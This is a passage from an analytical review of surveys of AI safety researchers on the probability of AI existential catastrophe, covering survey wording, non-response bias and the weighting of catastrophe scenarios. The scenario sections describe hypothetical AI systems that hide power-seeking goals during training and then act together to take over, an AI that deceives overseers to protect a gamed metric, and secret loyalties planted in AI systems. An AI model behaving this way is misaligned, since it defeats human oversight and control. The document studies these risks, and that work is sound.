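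As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the experiment on superforecasters or specialists, so it had not shown whether safety researchers' estimates would collapse in the same way. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most specialists had settled views and superforecasters had practice with probabilities. A critic replied that a much smaller effect could still be very large. If small-odds examples cut the summit attendees' answers by a factor of ten, their median would fall from 25% to 2.5%.

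AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey of machine-learning authors gives several reasons to doubt that people who answered "5%" often meant a tiny number. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million but felt obliged to give a whole percentage would say 0% or 1%. Many respondents answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they had all meant something tiny. People who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those from people who hadn't, even though they had presumably had more chances to compare the risk with other unlikely events.

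These arguments apply more strongly to safety researchers. The lowest published answer in the 2026 summit survey was 5%, and many of the attendees have argued about these probabilities for years. It would be surprising if someone who says 25% after that much debate meant one in a million. A shift from 25% to 10% is more plausible, and nobody has ruled it out.

Researchers can test which question formats work better by asking people about rare events with known frequencies. For example, they can ask how likely an American is to die from a bee sting, vary the format at random and compare the answers with death statistics. Karger described an experiment of this kind, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, in which some formats were producing more accurate answers than others after a few hundred participants. This doesn't show whether the same formats would also help people estimate the probability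 of an event that has never happened.

### What the 2020 team learned

A member of the 2020 survey team later wrote up the team's lessons. Before the launch, the team held about ten "walkthroughs", calls in which a tester filled in the survey while thinking aloud. The team learned more from these calls than it would have from emailed comments, and the calls took testers less effort. Testers were good at finding flaws but bad at fixing them. Several times the team made a change that one tester had suggested, only for the next tester to suggest reversing it.

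The author mainly regretted asking for exact probabilities of things that the field had only vague concepts for, because respondents could be answering different questions without the organisers noticing. "At least a 10% reduction in the value of the future" would be more precise than "existential catastrophe", but the author doubted that most respondents would accept any one precise definition for many of these concepts. The author recommended mixing exact questions with open-ended ones, or holding interviews. Bensinger's survey partly did this by including a comment field, where one respondent who answered 50% explained that they might have said 15%.

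A survey specialist said that open-ended questions take much more time and effort to answer, so some people tire and drop out, and those who do may differ from those who finish.

The author relayed advice to offer a list of probabilities instead of letting people write in their own, because people reason poorly about very small numbers. Bensinger thought that offering such a list had pulled the 2020 answers down. Both could be right, since a list helps people tell 0.1% from 0.001%, but its spacing also suggests where a normal answer lies. A list with as many options above 90% as below 10% would still help with small numbers and would reduce that suggestion. For specialists whose answers run from about 2% to 98%, an open field would probably work nearly as well as a list.

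The author also regretted not registering the team's hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, and advised anyone planning a large survey to recruit someone with survey experience.

Keeping the wording the same across surveys matters as much as choosing good wording. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), other researchers ran a follow-up to the 2016 machine-learning survey in 2019 but changed many of the questions, including the definition of human-level AI, which made much of their data hard to compare with the original. AI Impacts kept almost all of its own questions the same. It also tested them by having people think aloud, as the 2020 team did, and the question about losing control still got higher answers than the broader one. Having people think aloud can reveal that a question confuses them, but a survey team can learn whether an equally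 clear question would have produced a different number only by asking each version to a random part of its sample.

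## Who was asked, who answered, and how far could that distort the results?

A well-worded question still gives a misleading number if the people who answer it hold unusual views. Such views can become overrepresented when people choose whether to work on AI safety, when a survey team chooses whom to invite, and when invitees choose whether to reply. The response rate reflects only the last of these choices, and it is unknown for two of the main surveys.

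### Entering the field

Suppose 1,000 computer-science graduates study the arguments about AI risk, and 200 of them then put the probability of catastrophe at 30% while the other 800 put it at 2%. If half of the worried graduates and 5% of the others take jobs in AI safety, the field gains 100 worried people and 40 unworried ones. If all 140 answered a survey, their median estimate would be 30%, even though four out of five of the original graduates said 2%.

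That survey would describe the field correctly, but its median wouldn't show what people generally conclude when they look into the matter. Nobody appears to have followed such a group of graduates, so the size of the effect is unknown. A survey of the field alone also can't show whether outsiders give lower numbers because of this selection or because they know less about the subject.

One forum reader of the 2026 summit results pointed out that the same problem should affect forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects AGI in a hundred years has less reason to make a career of AI safety. People who worry mainly about the harms AI does today often call themselves AI ethicists, and few of them would attend a summit on existential security.

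### Choosing whom to invite

| Survey | How people got in | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Staff of about a dozen safety and governance organisations, and independent researchers | 56% (75 of 135) |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Staff of six organisations, and people who had recently left OpenAI | About 38% (44 of about 117) |
| AE Studio, 2024 | Open link on two forums | Unknown |
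| O'Brien and colleagues, 2024–25 | Authors of key papers, and specialists found by other means | About 10% (53 of 515) |
| Summit organisers, 2026 | Attendees of one event who agreed to publication | Unknown |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at six AI publication venues | 15% (2,778 of 18,459 working addresses) |

The 2020 and 2021 lists had four organisations in common: MIRI, the funder Open Philanthropy, and university research centres in Oxford and Berkeley. Only Bensinger's 2021 list included OpenAI and DeepMind, though none of his respondents named DeepMind as their employer. The 2020 list had more small groups and more groups whose main subject was not advanced AI.

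The two teams also looked for different people within each organisation. Clarke and colleagues wanted people who had taken the time to form their own views about existential risk from AI, while Bensinger wanted anyone who researched long-term AI topics. He guessed that his list had more alignment researchers who had never thought much about forecasting the risk. He thought the 2020 list had more people who had carefully worked out an estimate but spent most of their time on something else, such as biosecurity.

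Sending a survey to a list of organisations makes it possible to calculate a response rate, although Bensinger's count of invitations was rough. His contact at OpenAI posted the survey in a chat channel with 85 members and guessed how many of them fitted Bensinger's description. The contact in Oxford thought that five to eight of the recipients there might not belong. Errors of this size hardly matter, since leaving out eight people would raise the response rate only from 38% to 40%.

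An open link can reach people no organiser would have thought of, but it favours forum readers with time to spare. AE Studio's post *Survey for alignment researchers!* described the survey as short and anonymous, but one reader who started it found it long and gave up. This reader expected the sample to lean towards junior people, and the "leaders" in it to run small or informal organisations.

AE Studio replied that the survey took about 15 minutes, that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work, and that about 75% had been doing that work for more than a year. Its write-up, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, also lists respondents' employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

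The respondents were mostly working alignment researchers, not the heads of the best-known teams. Most were under 30. In a sample of about 125, 18% (more than 20 people) led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, so many of those organisations were probably small. The list of respondents' employers includes any organisation that at least one respondent named. Neither DeepMind nor MIRI is on it, though some of their staff may have answered without naming an employer.

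The reward may also have biased the sample. AE Studio rewarded participants in the alignment survey with $40 donations to AI safety organisations, a reward that appeals most to people who already value that work. Grace and colleagues offered $50 or an equivalent donation, and the $50 could appeal to sceptics as much as to anyone else.

Inviting paper authors reaches people who have done the research, whatever forums they read. But the result then depends on which papers the survey team considers important, and the authors judge their own subjects. O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents had favoured their own areas, because the answers were anonymous. They spread the invitations about evenly across subjects, but the replies were uneven, so they invited another 45 people in February 2025 to fill the gaps. Even then, 29 of the 105 areas had too few ratings to analyse. Some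 respondents may also have received the survey from a colleague rather than the team, in which case fewer than 53 of the 515 people invited replied.

### The dispute over the summit's guest list

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, which is invitation-only. The Centre's announcement of an earlier summit, *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, described the intended guests as professionals who work on existential risks directly or indirectly, for example by making grants.

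When the organisers published the 2026 results, one critic objected in the forum discussion that the guests came largely from a single circle of opinion, which represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers' reading list included memos by prominent members of this circle urging more work on the danger of a group using AI to seize power, and attendees then answered in the survey that this danger deserved more resources. The critic saw this as an echo chamber because the organisers had chosen guests partly for their views, given them the memos, and presented their answers as agreement among the field's leaders.

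One of the organisers conceded that the agenda and some of the most popular memos had stressed this risk, and that some people had answered the survey after reading them. But the organiser thought, without having the full data, that many attendees had probably answered before reading any memos. The organisers also soon began ranking the memos by attendees' votes. Several memos about the risks of AI that does what its owners want ranked very high, while some that the organisers had picked ranked lower. Part of the reason for the survey was that people already disagreed about how the field spent its resources.

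This answers the complaint about the memos better than the complaint about the guest list, because the votes came from attendees, and different guests might have voted differently. The memos' effect would be easy to check by comparing the answers received before and after the memos went out. The memos should have affected answers about the probability of catastrophe much less than answers about resources, since the disputed memos were about priorities.

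Another commenter listed five schools of thought outside the circle: MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study how many AI systems and institutions interact, and Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of these were decently represented. More MIRI staff and pause campaigners would probably have raised the summit's median of 25%, while more academics would probably have lowered it.

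The same commenter was more troubled that a gathering of this size mixes a few people who shape the debate with many who don't, and that all their answers count equally. The commenter judged a guest list by whether it included the fiercest critics of the majority view from each school of thought, and guessed that the summit would get a middling score.

### How far could the silent people move the result?

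One way to measure how far missing replies could distort a survey's results is to assume nothing about the people who didn't reply. The researcher fills in the missing answers with the lowest possible values, then with the highest, and reports the range between the two results. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces this approach to work that the economist Charles Manski published in 1989.

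In 2020, 75 of the 135 people invited replied. The median of all 135 answers would be the 68th, counting from the lowest. If the 60 people who didn't reply would all have given lower numbers than everyone who did, that median is the 8th lowest of the 75 answers received. If they would all have given higher numbers, it is the 68th lowest. The median for everyone invited therefore lies between the 11th and 91st percentiles of the answers received.

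In 2021, 44 people replied and about 73 did not. Because nonrespondents were the majority, their answers could have put the median anywhere from 0% to 100%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the nonrespondents. The same is true of any survey with a response rate below 50%.

The mean always has limits, because nobody can answer less than 0% or more than 100%. If *r* is the response rate and *m* is the mean of the answers received, then:

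lowest possible mean = r × m

highest possible mean = r × m + (1 − r) × 100%

This gives a range of 13% to 57% for the 2020 survey, which had a mean of 23%, and 15% to 77% for Bensinger's second question, which had a mean of 40%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls such limits worst-case bounds and stresses that they do not depend on sample size. Inviting more people would narrow them only if a larger share replied.

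Non-response could explain the gap between Bensinger's mean of 40% and the 2020 survey's 23%, but only if the people who didn't answer Bensinger were far less worried than those who did. His 73 non-respondents would have had to average about 13% to bring his mean down to 23%. That is possible, since several people who did reply gave numbers below 13%. To raise the 2020 mean to 40%, that survey's 60 non-respondents would have had to average about 61%, which is much harder to believe.

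There is little evidence on whether the people who replied were typical of those asked. Bensinger found that about 28% to 30% of people replied and named an employer, whether they received the survey early or late in the month, but these rates don't measure their opinions. He also suggested that his two-question survey might have attracted people who were too busy or uninterested to take the longer 2020 survey.

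People who think catastrophe is likely can also have reasons not to respond. In the forum discussion of *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, a participant in the 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about giving high probabilities, because they might make the respondent or the whole community look weird. This person gave honest numbers anyway, but if others who felt the same unease closed the survey instead, the 2020 results are too low.

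### How much did MIRI's staff matter?

An overrepresented group can also distort a survey's results. MIRI's staff, the most worried group in 2021, were 19% of the people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, but 2% (one of 43) in the 2020 survey.

The effect is simple to estimate. On Bensinger's second question, MIRI's staff averaged about 80% and everyone else, including those who named no employer, about 35%. If MIRI's staff had made up 2% of the sample, the mean would have been:

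0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 35% ≈ 36%

The actual mean was about 40%, so the change removes only four of the 17 points between the two surveys.

This is less certain because 17 people named no employer. If five of them also worked at MIRI and averaged 80%, everyone else would have averaged about 29%, and the reweighted mean would be about 30%. Even this generous assumption leaves seven of the 17 percentage points unexplained.

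The right share for MIRI staff may not be 2% either. They were 17 of the roughly 117 people on Bensinger's list, or 15%, so they were only slightly over-represented among those who named an employer. How many of them belong in a sample of the field depends on how the field is defined, and the two teams defined it differently.

### Evidence from surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers in general offer much more evidence about people who don't reply. In the early 2010s, Müller and Bostrom asked AI experts when machines would reach human-level intelligence, and worried that people who thought the idea was unlikely or confused would ignore the survey. One conference speaker refused to take part, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

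*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a follow-up with 28 randomly chosen non-respondents, who were urged by personal email to respond. Three did, and all three expected human-level machines earlier than the mean of their group. Their answers don't support the idea that the non-respondents were sceptics, but the other 25 never replied, and the firmest sceptics were likely among them.

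Later teams used public information to compare respondents with non-respondents. The 2016 survey of machine-learning authors had a response rate of 21%, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports only small differences between the two groups in citations, seniority, gender and country. The 2019 survey had a response rate of 20%, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents were less productive or less cited than non-respondents and more likely to work at universities.

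The 2023 comparison covered 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average invited person, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%.

Respondents in universities and in industry both gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, so having too few people from industry should hardly affect the overall median. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but made up only about a tenth of the sample. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, so having too few of them would, if anything, make the overall median too low. These comparisons don't show whether sceptics within each group were less likely to reply.

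Grace and colleagues tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they responded. Their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and they sent at least four reminders. Field, who got responses from about 10% of the 1,090 people he emailed, disclosed more about the topic. The consent form for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* stated that participants would answer questions about AI safety and read an excerpt from "an AI threat model or related material", so anyone who disliked the subject could leave before the first question.

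The 2023 survey's 15% response rate is normal for its size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but around 10% was typical for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. The University College London team's survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate.

About 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculated that the median answer would still be 5% if the least worried 5% had left early and another 5% had skipped the second set of questions about extinction.

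AI Impacts' best evidence that people already worried about AI did not produce its 5% median comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about the subject.

People who have thought about the risk and dismiss it may still decline to take part. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they had declined. Only 12 used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as a campaign to slow AI down. If a tenth of all non-respondents in 2023 stayed away for reasons like these and would all have given lower numbers than every respondent, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers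 received. The answer at that percentile was still 5%.

Nonresponse could distort the mean more. On the question about AI advances, respondents averaged 16%. If the 85% who didn't reply would have averaged 3%, the mean for everyone asked would be about 5%.

### The criticism in Scientific American

Several researchers told Scientific American that the 2023 survey had an alarmist slant. Dietterich, who had declined to take part, complained that respondents had to assume for some questions that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

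Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers' emails asking for more work. She suspected that the sample was missing busy senior people, which fits the low response rate among highly cited authors. She also objected that the team had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Comparing respondents with non-respondents can't correct for that omission, because the comparison covers only people who received an invitation.

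Other critics pointed to the survey's funding, some of which came from organisations linked to effective altruism. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought. She also argued that at least one survey should ask about extinction. AI Impacts has since added that such funding is easy to find, so it has little reason to please any particular funder. It also said that much of the money goes to paying respondents, to reduce bias.

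The team's affiliations don't seem to have affected who replied. In 2022 Grace varied the names and logos on the invitations, including those of Oxford, MIRI and AI Impacts, and every combination of logos had a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. This was not a careful experiment, because she was trying to raise the response rate and changed other things at the same time.

AI Impacts has suggested a better test for non-response bias, which is to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the answers change. It has about 15,000 non-respondents, so it could afford to do this only for a sample. A team surveying safety researchers could offer the higher payment to every non-respondent, since there were only 60 in 2020.

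## Which kinds of catastrophe do researchers think most likely?

Two researchers who both put the risk at 10% may fear different events, such as AI systems escaping human control or a war in which every AI system obeys its own side's generals. Clarke and colleagues' 2020 survey, described in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, appears to be the only one in which safety researchers compared the likelihood of such events. Its 75 respondents took an AI catastrophe as given and judged how likely each of five scenarios and an "other" option was.

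Early discussion of AI risk centred on a single scenario, described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Critics later attacked it and others proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts. By 2020, it was no longer clear which scenario the experts believed.

### The five scenarios

In the first scenario, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of taking over the world. Astral Codex Ten suggests this could happen fast because AI systems slightly better than people might speed up AI research, or because a fairly small increase in computing power might produce a huge increase in intelligence. The survey team named the scenario "Superintelligence" after Bostrom's 2014 book, but later said the name was probably a mistake because the book describes many other scenarios.

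The second scenario involves many AI systems. Training favours systems that appear to do their job well, and a system that secretly seeks influence has every reason to do so, since good work keeps it in use and earns it responsibility. Many such systems could behave perfectly for years, until something unusual weakens people's control and the systems all start pursuing their real goals at once. Humanity then dies out or permanently loses all influence over the future.

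In the third scenario, AI systems trained to improve statistics take over more of society, and people permanently lose some of their influence even though the statistics look good. This can happen without any system rebelling. It is easier to train AI to raise a number, such as a company's profit, than to give people what they really want. For example, an AI system told to lower the crime rate might make crimes harder to report, and then deceive anyone who might close the loophole. Respondents were supposed to exclude cases where either of the first two scenarios also occurred.

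The fourth scenario is a war between humans that causes an existential catastrophe and would not have done so without AI. A country that gets powerful AI first might attack before its rivals catch up, or the rivals might strike early because they expect such an attack. AI might also undermine nuclear deterrence.

The fifth is deliberate misuse outside such a war. Terrorists might use AI to invent a weapon that destroys the world, or a dictatorship might use it to crush dissent forever.

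The first three scenarios are forms of misalignment. In the last two, the AI systems may do exactly what their users want.

### No favourite, and little confidence

The median weight was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". The mean was between 15% and 18% for each of the five and 25% for "other".

Although these figures are similar, most respondents didn't spread their weights evenly. Almost two-thirds (64%) gave 10% or less to at least three options, and each of the five scenarios had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

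The middle half of respondents gave the hostile superintelligence weights of 5% to 20%. On average, a respondent's weight for it was 13 percentage points from the mean. The average distance was between 9 and 18 points for each of the six options. If respondents had split into six equal groups, each completely certain of a different option, the average distance would have been about 28 points.

Respondents also rated their confidence in their own answers from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds on a fair die). The median rating was 2.

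In the comments, Rob Bensinger asked whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another. One of the survey's authors replied that there were only weak correlations between some scenarios, but warned that they might have been stronger if the team had not asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. If six weights have to add up to 100% and all vary equally, the correlations between them will average −0.2 even when respondents don't form groups with similar views, because more weight on one scenario leaves less for the rest. But a group that feared both war and misuse, for example, should have produced a clear positive correlation between the two.

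According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author had seen the unpublished full results, people in government and policy work leaned slightly towards war and misuse, and technical people towards misalignment. Their estimates differed roughly as much as 10% differs from 15%. People may choose a field because of the scenario they fear, or they may come to fear what they study. Either way, inviting more policy researchers would have shifted the overall results towards war and misuse.

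"Other" had the highest median, but it covers everything the team didn't list, so respondents didn't necessarily consider any single unlisted scenario more likely than war. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. The team concluded that researchers should develop more scenarios and compare them in more detail, especially since the hostile superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others but wasn't rated more likely. It acknowledged that continued disagreement after several attempts at clarification could also mean that progress on these questions is difficult.

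Most respondents (69%) said they now gave the hostile superintelligence scenario a lower probability than in their first year in the field. This may be because nearly all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Someone who had known of only one way for AI to destroy the future, and then learned of four more, would have to shift some probability from the first to the others, even if the first still seemed just as plausible.

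### Why the medians do not add or multiply

If AI has caused an existential catastrophe, one of the six options must have happened, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but the six medians add up to at most 82.5% (five times 12.5%, plus 20%). The medians for the three misalignment scenarios add up to at most 37.5%, but the median respondent gave those three a combined probability of 50%.

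These figures are consistent because a median ignores how far the high answers lie above it, and a different few respondents gave each scenario a high weight. The five imaginary respondents below illustrate this. Each respondent's weights add up to 100%, and the five total probabilities have the same median (10%) and mean (23%) as those in the real survey.

| Respondent | Total probability of an AI catastrophe | Weight: hostile superintelligence | Weight: influence-seeking systems | Weight: easily measured goals | Weight: war, misuse and other | First three weights together | Probability of a superintelligence catastrophe |
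|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 5% | 5% | 10% | 35% | 50% | 50% | 0.25% |
| C | 10% | 40% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% | 4% |
| D | 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 30% | 4% |
| E | 60% | 50% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 85% | 30% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 4% |
| Mean | 23% | 23% | 15% | 15% | 47% | 53% | 7.7% |

Each of the three misalignment scenarios has a median of 10%, but the median respondent gives the three a combined 50%, more than the 30% reached by adding the medians. Means can be added, and those for the three scenarios (23%, 15% and 15%) total 53%.

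The last column is each person's total probability multiplied by the weight they give the hostile superintelligence, and its median is 4%. Multiplying the two medians instead gives 1% (10% of 10%), which is too low by a factor of four. The person with the median total, C, gives the hostile superintelligence much more than the median weight.

Multiplying the means doesn't work either. It gives 5.3%, but the mean of the last column is 7.7%, because the most worried person, E, also gives this scenario the most weight. In general:

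mean of (total × weight) = mean total × mean weight + covariance

The covariance is positive if people with high totals tend to give the scenario high weights, and negative if they tend to give it low weights. The 2020 team did not publish the covariance. The published results therefore don't support a statement such as "researchers see a 1% chance of an AI-driven existential war", which comes from multiplying the two medians.

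Each scenario is one kind of AI catastrophe, so a respondent can't consistently think it more likely than AI catastrophe overall. The median probability of any one scenario, such as war, therefore can't be above the overall median of 10%. If each respondent's weights add up to 100%, the mean probabilities of the six options must add up to the mean total of 23%, an average of just under 4% each. Some could be well above that average and others well below it.

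Even these statements need some care, because the published means add up to more than 100%. The means for the five scenarios range from 15% to 18%, which puts the total, including "other", between 100% and 115%. The rule about skipping unfamiliar scenarios may explain the excess, since the people who estimate a scenario are those who have thought about it most, and they may take it more seriously than those who skipped it.

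The 10% total includes war, misuse and catastrophes that people survive, so the median for extinction from unaligned AI can't be higher than 10% and is probably much lower. Astral Codex Ten overlooked this when it concluded that most people working on alignment give a probability of about 10% to unaligned AI causing human extinction.

### Where the scenarios overlap

The means may also add up to more than 100% because some catastrophes fit two scenarios. Suppose a terrorist group builds an AI system to exterminate humanity, and the system quickly takes over the world. This would be both misuse and a takeover by a single system with hostile goals. The scenario descriptions excluded some overlaps, such as misuse in an AI-driven war, but not this one.

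The survey's testers disagreed about whether to make the scenarios mutually exclusive. Several respondents later complained that the scenarios overlapped, and a member of the team agreed.

Overlap between the categories most affects the measure of disagreement. Two researchers may expect the same future, in which an ambitious general relies on AI systems that turn out to have their own goals, but one classifies it as misuse and the other as influence-seeking systems. Their answers then look like a disagreement about what will happen. It is impossible to tell from the published numbers how much of the spread comes from such differences in classification.

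When a reader tried to use the scenarios' weights to estimate how valuable different kinds of work are, one of the authors objected, partly because the scenarios overlap. The reader thought the three misalignment scenarios overlapped little with the two in which people do the harm. If so, the 50% that the median respondent gave to misalignment is more reliable than the weights of the individual scenarios. That 50% also suggests that a typical respondent thought about half the danger came from something other than the takeover scenarios the field was best known for.

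### The split by cause in 2021

Bensinger divided the risk differently in a survey nine months later. The median estimate was a 20% chance of a drastic loss of value caused by too little technical safety research, and a 30% chance of one caused by AI systems not doing what their deployers intended.

The two questions overlap. If AI systems cause a disaster by pursuing the wrong goals, and they do so because too few people studied how to prevent it, the disaster counts under both questions, so adding 20% and 30% would count it twice.

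The mean answers to the two questions were about 30% and 40%. For each respondent, the second answer exceeds the first by the probability of misalignment disasters that research could not have prevented, minus the probability of other disasters that it could have. On average, respondents therefore gave at least 10 of the roughly 40 percentage points they assigned to misalignment to disasters that would happen despite an enormous research effort.

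The comments in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* suggest further reasons why research might not be enough. One respondent, who answered 20% and 50%, considered work on deploying AI very important but did not count it as technical research. Another, who answered 15% and 50%, said human preferences might be too incoherent for any AI system to satisfy. In that case, a system could only change people's preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfy those.

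One respondent thought the two answers should be close together (25% and 30%), because a civilisation that paused everything for a huge safety project would evidently accept somewhat less competitive AI systems, and could therefore remove most of the risk.

One respondent gave the first cause a higher probability (10%) than the second (5%), and thought that a massive research effort might also fix failures of cooperation, including those that lead to nuclear war or leave societies unable to resist authoritarian rule. On this view, too little technical research could cause a catastrophe that Clarke and colleagues' respondents would have classified as war or misuse.

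The second question left out deliberate misuse, but some respondents may have had it in mind anyway. One who answered 50% to both questions described a future in which governments use AI to speed up science enormously. The first danger they listed was that individuals might do bad things with powerful AI before new technology had ended scarcity.

### People seizing power with AI

Clarke and colleagues put terrorists and would-be dictators in the same category, so their results don't show how much weight respondents gave to people seizing power. This scenario is now prominent, and it was the category of risk that attendees at the 2026 summit most wanted the field to work on more.

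Today even a dictator depends on soldiers who follow orders, officials who run the state and workers who keep the economy going. If AI systems did all this work and obeyed one person, nobody could stop that person by refusing to cooperate, so the resulting regime could be permanent. The head of an AI company might also give its systems a secret loyalty, which they could pass on to the systems they help to design. If the armed forces later adopted those systems, the loyalty would come with them.

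This scenario is much like an AI takeover. In both, superhuman AI systems seize power, but here they do it for a small group of people rather than for themselves. It may be hard to tell the two apart if the systems let a human leader believe he is in charge.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, reports that many of them still saw takeover by misaligned AI, the field's traditional concern, as the main threat. The interviewer found more opposition to such standard views than expected.

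No one appears to have repeated the 2020 survey since people using AI to seize power became a prominent concern. The nearest substitute is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for which 272 AI experts separately estimated the probability that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Its threshold for catastrophic harm is far below an existential catastrophe.

| Risk | If current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective safety measures |
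|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

As in 2020, no risk stands out. The 95% confidence interval for centralisation of power runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, which includes every other figure in the middle column. That category is much broader than a coup, since it includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each figure comes from a different group of 34 to 163 people, who may have been unusually worried about their own subject.

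These probabilities can't be used as scenario weights because the same bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and one catastrophe could make another more likely. Adding just the 18 risks that the experts put at 10% or more would give at least 180%. The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and the study warns against inferring it from the separate figures.

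Each expert, whatever their speciality, also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27% of experts, followed by centralisation of power at 23.5%.

The ranking is different for smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts and superforecasters about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, along with transport accidents. This ranking is weak evidence about existential catastrophes, because an error that cuts power to a city's hospitals could easily kill 50 people, but there is no obvious way it could kill everyone.

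To estimate how much of the total danger comes from AI, the institute asked for the probability that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, first from AI and then from any cause. It divided the first answer by the second for each respondent and then took the median of the results, which avoids the error of combining medians. The median expert attributes 67% of this risk over the century to AI if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, and roughly 30% if progress is slow. Someone with the individual answers from 2020 could likewise calculate the probability of each scenario by multiplying each respondent's two numbers before taking the median.

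The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about authoritarian rule. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts the chance that at least two of the eight will have become authoritarian by 2040 at roughly 25%. But the forecast covers any slide into authoritarianism, including one that voters or protesters later reverse, so it doesn't measure the chance of a permanent seizure of power.

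## At which step of the argument do respondents disagree?

Scenario weights divide the risk by kind of catastrophe. One can also break a single kind into steps that must all happen, then multiply the steps' conditional probabilities to get the probability of the whole chain. Two people with different totals can then see which steps they disagree on.

The surveys of safety researchers do not appear to have included separate questions about each step of the argument. The best evidence comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joseph Carlsmith wrote in 2021 while working for Open Philanthropy, and from the reviewers and superforecasters who later gave their own probabilities for the steps in its argument.

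### Carlsmith's six premises

The report is about misaligned AI systems taking power from humanity by 2070. The systems it has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
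2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways and cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage in total (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
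6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is the report's estimate:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% because he thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems before deployment, and fear of lawsuits and regulation would make companies careful. He also gave the fifth 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and very far from the end of human control.

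In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. He had never considered the first figure stable. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind, and the total ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for every premise.

### Where the reviewers part ways

Open Philanthropy asked people to review the report, and twelve agreed to publish their comments. Their totals ranged from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Four reviewers were below 1%, and three were at 30% or above.

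The answers of Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, and David Thorstad, a philosopher, were near opposite ends of the range. The table compares their answers with those of Carlsmith and a group of superforecasters who responded later.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
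| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. Very costly failures | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
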